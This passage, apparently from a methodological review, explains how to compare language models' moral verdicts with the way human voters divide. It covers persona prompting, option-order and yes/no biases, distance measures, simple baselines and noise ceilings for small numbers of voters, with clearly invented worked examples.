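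Other changes had less consistent effects. Worked examples improved predictions about hate speech but worsened those about chatbot replies. Larger models generally did better, though the gain was clearer in predicting the majority than the split on divisive items. On most of the tests, much smaller models trained on thousands of human labels beat all the large ones.

### Playing a person, or pooling several models

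In persona prompting, the researcher describes a different person in each query about a case and counts the answers. The method assumes that each answer is like a random draw from people of that description, but Jang and colleagues found that it mostly isn't. They tested 100 combinations of persona and survey question, and had GPT-4o answer each one 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, the answer never changed.

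Over 100 questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas had an average error of 0.46. Asking the model once for the percentages, without personas, gave an average error of 0.22. Basing the personas on the survey respondents didn't reduce the error, so unrepresentative personas weren't the problem.

Giving a model a persona can also produce stereotyped answers. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, 25% of the simulated answers were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% of real Democrats' answers. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the exaggeration.

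Jang and colleagues reduced the persona error from 0.46 to 0.36 by randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. The personas' answers were so uniform that almost any extra variety would bring them closer to people's, so they also checked whether the variety was meaningful. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. This is a reasonable fix if an application needs individual simulated respondents. If it needs only the overall split, developers can ask the model for percentages without using personas.

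Pooling means asking several models for a verdict and counting each model as one voter. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 77% of the forum dilemmas, so a pool has some variety even if each model rarely changes its answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides evidence that this variety is informative, because models disagreed with each other more about texts that also divided human labellers.

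Pooling one verdict from each of four models can produce only shares of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and adding a second version of one model gives its developer an extra vote. The models aren't a sample of any population, and they may all lean the same way because they learned from similar text. Pooling is therefore better for flagging cases that may be contested than for estimating how people divide on them.

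### Order, wording and refusals

The order in which a question lists its options can change a model's verdict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed an ordinary model's choice in 14.3% of MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) deals with this by presenting every pair of acts in both orders. Order also affects people's moral judgments, but researchers haven't settled whether it affects models more.

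Answers to yes-or-no questions can also depend on which word expresses approval and which is listed first. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million queries. Some queries asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it. A consistent model would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning endorsed the same course 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The word itself accounted for 70 points of the gap and its position for the rest, although the estimate is based on incomplete data.

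GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on this test, with a gap of 8 points. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied everything else, the model still strongly favoured whichever verdict affirmed the question, a bias that balancing the order isn't enough to reveal.

The biases were largest where a model was close to undecided, so they are especially likely to distort results on contested cases. In the extreme case, a model that always picks the first option will appear to split 50-50 once the researcher averages over both orders. It would look like a good match for a divided public, even though its answers don't depend on the story.

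Huang's remedy was to remove the printed options. The model stated its decision in its own words, and a second model recorded it. When two models from different developers recorded the same answers, they agreed on 99.3% of them and never recorded opposite decisions. The method requires at least one extra query per answer.

The rest of the prompt matters too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts. So did moving the same instructions to the system message, which is the part of a prompt that developers use for standing instructions. For comparison, about 8% of verdicts changed when nothing was altered. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), all 12 models chose compromises and other alternatives less often when the prompt stopped mentioning criteria such as practical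 feasibility. For a comparison with people, the best wording is usually the one that the people saw, and a second wording can show how much depends on it. (Scherrer and colleagues built this kind of averaging into MoralChoice.)

Models sometimes give no verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* gave models only the story and no instructions, and 21% of replies took no position. Huang's experiment explicitly asked for a decision, and both models used to record the verdicts found a clear one in 97.5% of replies. So a missing verdict often means the model treated the prompt as a request for advice.

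Models may also refuse to give a verdict. Ni and colleagues had to replace one model because it wouldn't classify hate speech, and some of Huang's models refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. Excluding refusals can change the result considerably. If 12 of 20 replies are "acceptable", 4 are "unacceptable" and 4 are refusals, "acceptable" makes up 75% of the verdicts but 60% of the replies. It is best to report both figures.

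### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much depends on whose behaviour or opinion the question is about. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a family member. Six models answered three questions about each of 432 versions:

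- "Is it right to report it in that situation?"
- "Do people report it in that situation?"
- "Do you report it in that situation?"

On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time to the first and third questions, but only about half the time to the second. Their answers to the second question, about people, also depended much more on how close the witness was to the culprit. A researcher who used only the first question might conclude that family loyalty had little effect on the models' answers, even though it clearly affected their answers to the second.

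The second question doesn't quite ask a model to state proportions, though, because the model has to answer "yes" or "no" about people in general. The figure of one half therefore describes its answers across scenarios, not the share of people it expects to report a given crime. The study also doesn't show whether the predictions were right, because the four people in its small pilot of 80 scenarios judged whether the witness *should* report the crime, not whether most people would.

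The same distinction applies to the brother's case. Someone might refuse to pay and feel bad about it, or pay while thinking it would have been fine to refuse. Forum votes record what people judge acceptable, so to match them, a researcher would ask the model what percentage of voters would call the refusal acceptable, not what percentage would refuse.

### A procedure for one case

The following steps cover both a model's own verdicts and its prediction about people:

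1. Start from the question that the human voters answered, and write one alternative wording. If the voters could ask for more information, give the model that option too.
2. Ask for the model's own verdict without a persona, using both wordings and both orders equally often. Avoid "yes" and "no" as answers.
3. Start a new conversation for each query and use temperature 1. Note the exact model, the date and any reasoning setting.
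4. In separate queries, ask what percentage of the voters would choose each verdict, and average the replies.
5. Look at the results for each wording and order before combining them, and count missing verdicts separately.

Here is an invented record of 20 queries about the brother's case. Sixteen ask for the model's own verdict:

| Options, in the order shown | Queries | In the narrator's favour | Against | No verdict |
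|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, unacceptable | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable, acceptable | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Not wrong, wrong | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, not wrong | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

In the other four queries, the model estimates what percentage of the forum's voters would call the refusal acceptable. Its answers are 62%, 58%, 66% and 62%. Their average, 62%, is very close to the 60% in the invented human vote.

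The model's verdicts favour the narrator in 12 of 15 cases (80%), which looks overconfident. But the share is 100% when the favourable option comes first and 57% when it comes second. If order made no difference, all three unfavourable verdicts would fall among the cases where the favourable option comes second about 8% of the time, so the difference could be chance, but it is worth checking.

Even without the order problem, 15 verdicts are too few to distinguish the model's share from the voters' 60%. If the verdicts are treated as independent draws, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. With 150 queries and the same split, the range would narrow to about 73% to 86%, which would show that the model is overconfident on this case, at least on average over these wordings and orders.

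## Measuring the distance between people and model

Which model matches people best can depend on the measure. Suppose three models judge the brother's case, on which people split 60 to 40 in favour of "acceptable". Model A answers "acceptable" 95% of the time, model B 40% and model C 50%. Model A is the only one that usually gives the majority's verdict. Model B's answers are exactly as divided as people's, but they lean the other way. Model C's percentages are the closest to people's.

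In the formulas below, P(v) is the share of people who chose verdict v, Q(v) is the model's share, and Σ denotes a sum over the verdicts.

### Distances between two sets of shares

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when people and model have no verdict in common. It equals the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for the model to match people. For model A it is ½ (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, so 35 answers in 100 would have to change. Model B scores 0.20 and model C 0.10. When there are only two verdicts, the distance is the gap between people's and the model's percentages for "acceptable", which is the measure Russo and colleagues use.

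Manhattan distance is the same sum without the factor of one half, or 0.70 for model A. Some researchers use the term for the gap on a single verdict, which is again 0.35, so it helps to check each study's formula before comparing their results.

The Jensen–Shannon distance builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

This divergence changes if P and Q swap places, and it is infinite if the model never gives a verdict that some people chose. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

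JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses it as its main measure because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1. The models score 0.37, 0.17 and 0.09, which puts them in the same order as before.

The upper limit is 1 only if the logarithms are to base 2. Some researchers use natural logarithms, and some leave out the square root, as *AcuityBench* (2026) does when it compares models with raters on the urgency of medical cases. Depending on these choices, model A's score could be 0.37, 0.31, 0.14 or 0.10.

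The Jensen–Shannon distance is also more sensitive than total variation to the loss of a small minority. The total variation distance is 0.10 if people split 55 to 45 and a model splits 45 to 55, and also if people split 90 to 10 and the model is unanimous. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.09 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. A researcher who cares most about whether a model ever gives the unpopular answer might prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance, but total variation is easier to explain.

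Cross-entropy on soft labels (the shares of votes) penalises a model according to how improbable it made each person's vote:

CE(P, Q) = −Σ P(v) log Q(v)

Penalties calculated with natural logarithms are measured in nats. Model A gave "unacceptable" only 5%, so each of the 40 people who chose it adds a penalty of 3.0, and the average over all 100 voters is 1.23. Model B scores 0.75 and model C 0.69. Even a perfect prediction of 60 to 40 scores 0.67, which is the entropy of the human vote. Subtracting this minimum leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.56 for model A, 0.08 for B and 0.02 for C. Without the subtraction, a low average score may just mean that the dataset has few contested cases, because the minimum for a 97 to 3 vote is only 0.13.

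Cross-entropy works badly with repeated sampling. If a model answers "acceptable" 20 times out of 20, its share for "unacceptable" is zero and the penalty is infinite. The usual fix is to add an imaginary answer of each kind, which gives a score of 1.26 on the brother's case. But if the model gives the same answer 100 times out of 100, the score worsens to 1.86 only because the researcher asked more often.

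A competition in predicting human disagreement used cross-entropy in earlier years. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) replaced it with Manhattan distance and, for ordered scales, earth mover's distance. The paper cites research showing that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively and that Manhattan distance is more suitable when there are two classes.

Cross-entropy does have one important advantage. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes it and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the shares, as strictly proper. This means that a predictor gets its best expected score only by giving the true shares. Baan and colleagues call total variation distance proper too, which is right if the researcher knows the human shares exactly. But suppose the dataset has only one vote per case, from a population that splits 60 to 40. A model that predicts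 60% then has an expected distance of 0.48, while one that predicts 100% has 0.40. So total variation can reward overconfidence when there are very few votes. (The next section deals with other errors from having few voters.)

### Matching the spread or the majority

Some measures capture only one feature of the distribution. The variance of a two-verdict vote is p(1 − p), where p is the share for either verdict, and it is largest at an even split. On the brother's case, the variance is 0.24 for people, 0.05 for model A, 0.24 for model B and 0.25 for model C. Model B matches people exactly because variance, like entropy, ignores which verdict is more common.

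Ni and colleagues correlate the two variances over all the cases in a dataset:

r = Corr(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the human and model shares on case i. A high correlation means that the model's answers are more divided on the cases that divide people more. This is useful if the aim is to flag contested cases, but it says nothing about the direction of the verdicts or about how divided the model is overall.

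Suppose that 60%, 80% and 97% of people choose "acceptable" on three cases. A model with shares of 10%, 30% and 47% has the wrong majority every time, yet its correlation with the human shares is 1. A model with shares of 94%, 96% and 99% is heavily overconfident on the first two cases, yet its correlation is about 0.99.

A small distance doesn't guarantee a good correlation either. Ni and colleagues give an example in which the human shares for two cases are 33% and 40%. Predictions of 40% and 33% are off by 7 points each and get the order wrong. Predictions of 15% and 40% are off by more, 9 points on average, but get the order right.

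Agreement with the majority is the share of cases on which the model and people have the same most common verdict. Model C's verdicts on the brother's case are tied, and Ni and colleagues leave such cases out. The measure is unstable when people are closely divided. If people split 51 to 49 and the model splits 49 to 51, the case counts as a disagreement, even though the distance between them is only 0.02. For cases with more than two possible verdicts, Baan and colleagues also use a stricter version that requires the model to rank all the verdicts in the same order as people do.

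| Measure on the brother's case | Model A (95/5) | Model B (40/60) | Model C (50/50) | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, in nats | 1.23 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agrees with the majority | Yes | No | Tie | Yes |

Developers sometimes train a model on the same measure they later use to test it. A model trained to minimise cross-entropy has an advantage when cross-entropy is the score, even on new cases. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) therefore adds the Brier score and the correlation between human and model entropies, which none of the models it compares were trained on.

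### Ratings on a scale

The distances so far ignore any order among the answers, which is a problem if people rate the refusal from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Suppose 60 of 100 people choose 7 and the other 40 choose 4. One model gives 8 in 60% of its answers and 4 in the rest. Another gives 1 in 60% and 4 in the rest. Both models have a total variation distance of 0.60 and a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.77 from the human ratings, although the first model's most common rating is one point above the human one and the second's is six points below it.

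Earth mover's distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, treats the share of answers at each point on the scale as a pile of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. For the first model, 60% of the answers must move one point, so the distance is 0.6. For the second, 60% must move six points, so the distance is 3.6.

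*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models with survey respondents, gives a formula that avoids having to find the cheapest move:

EMD(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

Here F_P(k) is the share of people who chose k or lower, F_Q(k) is the model's equivalent, and the sum runs over the points on the scale. On a nine-point scale the largest possible value is 8. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) divides by this maximum (the number of options minus one) so that questions with different numbers of options are comparable. Dividing by 8 here gives 0.075 and 0.45. The paper also excludes refusals to answer, since they have no place in the order. With two verdicts, earth mover's distance equals total variation.

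The formula treats neighbouring points as equally far apart. A step from 4 to 6 crosses from disapproval to approval and may mean more than a step from 7 to 9, but the formula gives both the same distance.

Earth mover's distance can also give too small a penalty to a model that removes all disagreement. If half of people choose 3 and half choose 7, a model that always answers 5 has a distance of 2, or 0.25 after dividing by 8. A model that always answers 7 gets the same score. Comparing the standard deviations of the ratings as well would show that neither model has any spread.

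### Baselines

Model C has the smallest distance on the brother's case, but it might answer 50/50 to everything. To tell whether a score reflects any knowledge of the cases, a researcher needs to compare it with the scores of very simple predictors.

A predictor that always gives the majority verdict has a total variation distance of 1 minus the consensus, which is 0.03 when people split 97 to 3 and 0.40 when they split 60 to 40. Any model that nearly always gives a single verdict on each case, and usually the majority one, will therefore match people well on clear cases and badly on contested ones, so a finding of this pattern could result simply from how the distance is calculated. If the model gives the minority verdict, its distance equals the consensus, which is 0.60 on the brother's case.

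A predictor that always answers 50/50 is farther from people the more they agree. Its distance is the consensus (the share of people who chose the majority answer) minus 0.5, which is 0.47 when people split 97 to 3 and 0.10 when they split 60 to 40. It does as well as a predictor that puts all its probability on the majority answer when the consensus is 0.75.

A third predictor gives the dataset's overall rate for every case. If 62% of all votes are "acceptable", it always predicts 62%. It can score well on a lopsided dataset without using the stories at all. The rate should come from cases outside the test set, because otherwise the predictions are partly based on the votes they are tested against.

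Here are the distances of all three on four invented cases:

| Case | People's "acceptable" share | Always the majority | Always 50/50 | Always 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother's degree | 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Same, but paying means missing rent | 97% | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Third case | 79% | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Fourth case | 12% | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Average | 62% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

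A real model with an average of 0.22 would beat two of these predictors and still be worse than one that ignores minorities altogether. (The majority predictor does have to know which side won, so beating it is harder than it sounds.)

The choice of baseline can change the interpretation of a result. On SCRUPLES, a predictor that gives each of the five verdicts 20% has a cross-entropy of 1.609 nats. Lourie and colleagues attribute that score to a predictor that uses only the verdicts' overall frequencies, but their published frequencies imply a score of about 1.13 for that predictor. (This is approximate because those frequencies count every vote equally, while the score counts every anecdote equally.) Their best model scored 1.027 on the same part of the data, and they estimate that the best possible score is 0.735. The model has therefore covered two thirds of the distance from 1.609 to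 the best possible score, but only about a quarter of the distance from 1.13.

Checking baselines against the formulas can also reveal possible errors. Meister and colleagues report an average distance of 0.363 for an even split over all the options and 0.712 for always choosing the most popular one. The second figure would mean that the most popular answer had an average share of only 29%. With that top share on a four-option question, such as their book ratings, an even split could be no more than about 0.11 from the distribution of people's answers, well below the reported average of 0.363. One possible explanation is that the second calculation left out a factor of one half. Including it would give a distance of 0.356 and a more plausible average top share of 64%.

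Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built a baseline into the score itself. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, and its score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where U is an even split over the options. A perfect prediction gets 100 and an even split gets 0. Of the 45 models they tested, ten scored below zero, so an even split would have been closer to people on average.

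Applied to the brother's case alone, the formula gives model A a score of −250, because the even split is off by only 0.10. If people had split 50 to 50, the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the even split's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.25, the three models would score −40, 20 and 60. An even split can therefore score high on a contested case, but its average score over the dataset is zero.

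Comparisons between groups of people need a baseline too. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from a large US government survey to 43 models. After the researchers adjusted for biases in how models respond to the options, the models' answers were on average no closer to those of the US population than to an even split across the options. How evenly each group's own answers were spread could explain why the models seemed to represent some groups better than others. It could also explain Mongolia's high place in Liu and colleagues' ranking.

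Comparing people with each other helps show what counts as a large distance. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation distance of 0.49 between a group of models and human labellers, close to the 0.45 between two halves of the human labellers. A randomised version of the models' labels was 0.75 from the human ones.

### What an average hides

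Two models can have the same average distance from people but make very different errors. One might be off by 0.20 on each of ten cases. Another might match people perfectly on eight cases and give the opposite verdict on two where people were unanimous. Both have an average distance of 0.20, but the second would be much more worrying as an adviser.

Baan and colleagues recommend looking at the whole distribution of errors, not only its average. When they adjusted a language classifier's temperature, the average total variation distance between its predictions and human judgments fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Very large errors became rarer, but so did almost perfect matches with people.

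The average also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose every case in a dataset has a consensus of either 0.95 (clear) or 0.55 (contested). The predictor that always gives the majority verdict averages 0.09 if nine tenths of the cases are clear, and 0.41 if nine tenths are contested. A model can therefore seem to improve or get worse between two datasets without changing.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, show that a score based on majority labels can miss large errors in a model's predictions of how many people agree. Five people read each of 1,482 tweets about vaccines or immigration and judged whether it contained an argument with an unstated part. One model trained on vote shares agreed with the majority about as well as any other in the study. But it never predicted that more than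 62% of readers would see such an argument, and it predicted barely more than 50% for tweets where all five did.

A second model, trained to predict the number of votes and its own uncertainty about them, was no better than the first at matching the majority. But its average distance from the votes was 13% smaller, and the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the readers' disagreement rose from 0.17 to 0.28.

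Pastor and Oostdijk also measured calibration against the votes, for example whether tweets with a prediction of 60% got about 60% of the votes. A predictor that always gives the dataset's overall rate is perfectly calibrated, because that rate is the average share of votes. They therefore also subtracted the model's average prediction on unanimous "no" cases from its average on unanimous "yes" cases. This difference is 0 for any constant prediction and 1 for a perfect predictor. It was 0.19 for the first model and 0.29 for the second.

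### What to report

A small set of measures covers most of these problems for two-verdict cases:

- **Distance.** Average total variation distance, in bands of human consensus, with the three simple predictors beside it. For ratings, use earth mover's distance and compare standard deviations.
- **Lean.** The model's "acceptable" share minus people's. It is +0.35 for model A, −0.20 for B and −0.10 for C. The average shows whether the model is more lenient or stricter than people.
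- **Concentration.** The share of the model's most common verdict minus the human consensus. It is +0.35 for A, 0 for B and −0.10 for C. A positive value means that the model is overconfident.
- **Majority agreement.** The share of cases in each band on which model and people have the same most common verdict. This catches model B, whose concentration is perfect.
- **Correlation of variances.** One figure for the whole dataset. Within a band, people's variances are too similar for a correlation to mean much.

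Lean and concentration are signed measures, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model that is 30 points too lenient on half of the cases and 30 points too strict on the other half has an average lean of zero but an average distance of 0.30. Concentration errors can also cancel if a model is overconfident on contested cases and too divided on clear ones, so concentration needs a separate figure for each band.

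## How many human votes are enough

A model could predict exactly how a population divides over the brother's case and still fail to match the votes in a dataset. If 60% of forum members would call the refusal acceptable, a sample of 32 can't match that exactly, because 60% of 32 is 19.2, and the count will often be off by several votes. The *noise ceiling* is the average score a perfect predictor would get, given how few people voted. If the score is a distance, where lower is better, this average is a floor instead of a ceiling.

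### The gap that chance produces

If the true share of "acceptable" is p and n people vote independently, the probability that exactly k of them choose "acceptable" is

P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Multiplying each probability by the gap between k/n and p, and adding up the results, gives the expected gap. Here is the calculation for five voters from an evenly divided population:

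| "Acceptable" votes | Probability | Gap from 50% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.30 | 0.094 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.188 |

With four or five voters, a model that correctly predicts a 50% split will appear to be off by 19 percentage points on average. The expected gap falls to 14 points with eight voters, the median in SCRUPLES, to 7 points with 32, the average in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, and to 4 points with 100. As a fraction, the gap is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true proportion and n is the number of voters, so halving it takes four times as many voters.

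Sampling the model adds more noise. If 32 people vote and the model answers 32 times, a model that matches people perfectly still shows a gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split case. Most of this extra error is avoidable because more model answers are easy to collect. With 320 answers, the gap falls back to 0.07.

The floor is also higher on contested cases. With 32 voters, a perfect model's expected distance is 0.02 when people split 97 to 3, 0.04 when they split 90 to 10 and 0.07 when they split evenly. If a model's distance is larger on contested cases than on clear ones, some of that difference is therefore noise.

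It is safer to print the floor next to the score than to subtract it. *DefaultShift* (2026), which compares image generators, subtracts a floor estimated by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference distribution and averaging the distance between them. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because noise inflates the distance only when the model is close to people. On the brother's case, model A answers "acceptable" 95% of the time and people do so 60% of the time. A sample of voters is about as likely to land nearer to 95% as further away, so the average distance stays at 0.35, and subtracting the floor of 0.07 would make the model look closer to people than it is.

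### Consensus that isn't there

Suppose seven of eight voters call an act acceptable, and we want to estimate the share of the whole population that would agree. If every share from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), the estimate now follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its middle 95% runs from about 0.52 to 0.97, so the population could be almost evenly split or nearly unanimous.

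Small samples also exaggerate consensus on average, because any chance departure from an even split looks like agreement. When a population is evenly divided, samples of eight voters show an average consensus of 64%, and samples of 32 show 57%. With eight voters, 29% of evenly split cases will appear to have a consensus of 75% or more.

These errors also affect the results when a researcher sorts cases by observed consensus. In a dataset where every case truly splits 70 to 30 and gets eight votes, a perfect model would answer "acceptable" 70% of the time. About 14% of the cases would split four to four by chance, and the model would look overconfident by 20 points on those. About 26% would get seven or eight "acceptable" votes, and the model would look too divided on those. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model is too sure on contested cases and too unsure on clear ones.

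More voters reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 32 voters, a case whose true consensus is 0.75 has only a 46% chance of landing in the 0.7 to 0.8 band.

One remedy is to split the votes on each case at random, use one half to sort the cases and pick the majority verdict, and score the model on the other half. The errors that misplace a case are then independent of the errors in its score, so on average they no longer create a false appearance of overconfidence or division, though some cases will still be in the wrong band.

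### The best possible score on SCRUPLES

Lourie and colleagues developed a method called BEST to estimate the ceiling for a whole dataset. It is based on a hypothetical oracle that knows the true share of each verdict on every case but not how the particular voters in the dataset voted. The estimate takes four steps.

Case i has Nᵢ votes, of which Yᵢⱼ are for verdict j. If the votes are independent and pᵢ gives the true share for each verdict, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two verdicts.

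**Fit a prior to the whole dataset.** The true shares vary from case to case, and BEST assumes that they follow a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number αⱼ per verdict. The relative sizes of these numbers set the average shares. Their total, A, sets how much cases differ: a small A means that most cases are nearly unanimous, and a large A means that they all split in much the same way. Averaging over every possible pᵢ gives the probability of the votes on one case:

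P(Yᵢ | α) = [Γ(A) Γ(Nᵢ + 1) / Γ(Nᵢ + A)] × ∏ⱼ Γ(Yᵢⱼ + αⱼ) / [Γ(αⱼ) Γ(Yᵢⱼ + 1)]

Here ∏ means a product over the verdicts, and Γ extends the factorial, so that Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. This is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. The fitted α is the one that makes all the votes in the dataset most probable. (The published formula has Γ(N) and Γ(Y) where the standard one has Γ(N + 1) and Γ(Y + 1). Those terms don't involve α, so the slip doesn't affect the fit.)

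Updating the prior with the votes on case i gives a Dirichlet distribution for the true shares, with parameters αⱼ + Yᵢⱼ. The prior acts like extra votes based on the rest of the dataset, so eight unanimous votes don't imply a unanimous population.

The oracle's score is an average over several thousand repetitions. Each repetition draws a set of shares for each case from that case's updated distribution, treats them as the oracle's prediction, and scores them against the actual votes.

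When seven of eight votes agree and the prior is uniform, the oracle's expected cross-entropy is 0.44 nats. Copying the observed split would score 0.38, but only someone who had seen the votes could do that. On total variation distance, the oracle's expected score is 0.11, and copying would score 0.

Because people disagree, even a perfect predictor's expected cross-entropy stays above zero, no matter how many people vote. Its expected total variation distance is above zero only because the number of voters is limited, and it approaches zero as more people vote.

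Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated votes, where they knew the oracle's real score. When the simulation resembled the SCRUPLES anecdotes, the estimates were off by 0.1% for accuracy and cross-entropy and by 0.6% for macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts each verdict equally. With only three voters per case, the errors rose to 1.1% and 3.1%. When the true shares came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one, the errors were at most 1.1%.

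The method's other assumptions may not hold for real votes. It assumes that votes are independent, but forum users can read each other's comments, which may influence their votes. It also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to how they split, which is doubtful if divisive stories attract more comments.

On the held-out anecdotes, the oracle's estimated cross-entropy was 0.742, against 1.030 for the best model. In macro-F1, the oracle scored 0.707, people 0.490 and the best model about 0.30. People score below the oracle because each person gives their own verdict and may not know which verdict is most popular, so human performance is too low a target here. The gap in cross-entropy was smaller on the short paired actions, where the oracle scored 0.498 and the best model 0.566.

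The best of these models was built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the model scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The oracle's scores still apply because they depend only on the votes.

### A divisive case or an unsure model

Lourie and colleagues used the same mathematics to train models that predict both a split and how certain that prediction is. An ordinary network converts its raw outputs zⱼ into one share per verdict. In a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, each output becomes αⱼ = exp(zⱼ), and training maximises the likelihood above, using the vote counts for each case. The predicted share is αⱼ/A, the same formula an ordinary network uses, but the total A now measures how certain the model is of the split.

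For a case with two verdicts, a model could predict α = (50, 50) or α = (0.5, 0.5). Both predictions give each verdict an average share of 50%. Under (50, 50), each verdict's true share is almost certainly between 40% and 60%, so the model predicts with high confidence that the case is divisive. Under (0.5, 0.5), there is a 41% chance that more than nine in ten people agree, and either verdict is equally likely to be the one they agree on.

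The votes can show which prediction was better:

| Eight votes | Probability under (50, 50) | Probability under (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, either way | 1% | 39% |
| Four to four | 26% | 7% |

Training therefore rewards a model for claiming that a case is divisive only if the votes on such cases really do split.

The layer didn't make the predicted shares more accurate than simpler training on soft labels did. On the anecdotes used for development, RoBERTa's cross-entropy was 1.043 with majority labels and 1.027 with either soft labels or the layer. Soft labels gave a higher macro-F1 than the layer, 0.346 against 0.296. One possible reason is that the layer gives more weight to anecdotes with many votes, and a few have thousands. Neither score measures whether the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate.

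### Split halves and redrawn votes

Other ways to estimate a ceiling don't need a prior. The commonest is to divide the voters on each case into two random halves, calculate the share of "acceptable" in each, and correlate the halves across cases. The correlation r describes samples of half the real size, so researchers adjust it with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the full sample = 2r / (1 + r)

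If the halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability is 0.75. This is the limit on R², the squared correlation. The highest correlation expected from a perfect, noise-free prediction is its square root, 0.87. *VIPBench* (2026), which asks whether two recordings have the same speaker, reports a limit of 0.705 on R², so a correlation could reach 0.84. Comparing a model's correlation with the limit on R² would make the model look better than it is.

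The ceiling on correlation rises quickly with the first few voters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe places looked in images, the highest possible correlation was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The ceiling also depends on how much the cases differ. Some pairs in *VIPBench* had about 37 judgments each but low reliability, because nearly all the pairs got similar answers. A dataset of only contested dilemmas would have the same weakness, since chance would cause much of the variation between its cases.

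A model can match one group of people better than a second group does, so agreement between the two groups is not a ceiling on the model's score. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), one model ranked questions by how far they divided people along ideological lines. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the ranking from half the respondents, compared with 0.35 between the two halves. The model did better because its prediction contained no sampling noise, while both halves did. If a researcher estimates the model's share from repeated answers, that estimate has noise too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) then lowers the ceiling to √(human reliability × model reliability).

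The same problem affects distances. On an evenly split case with 32 voters, two halves of 16 will be 0.14 apart on average, twice the 0.07 that a perfect prediction would score against all 32. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, two halves of the labellers were 0.45 apart and the models scored 0.49. A perfect prediction would have scored below 0.45, so the models were more than 0.04 from the best possible score.

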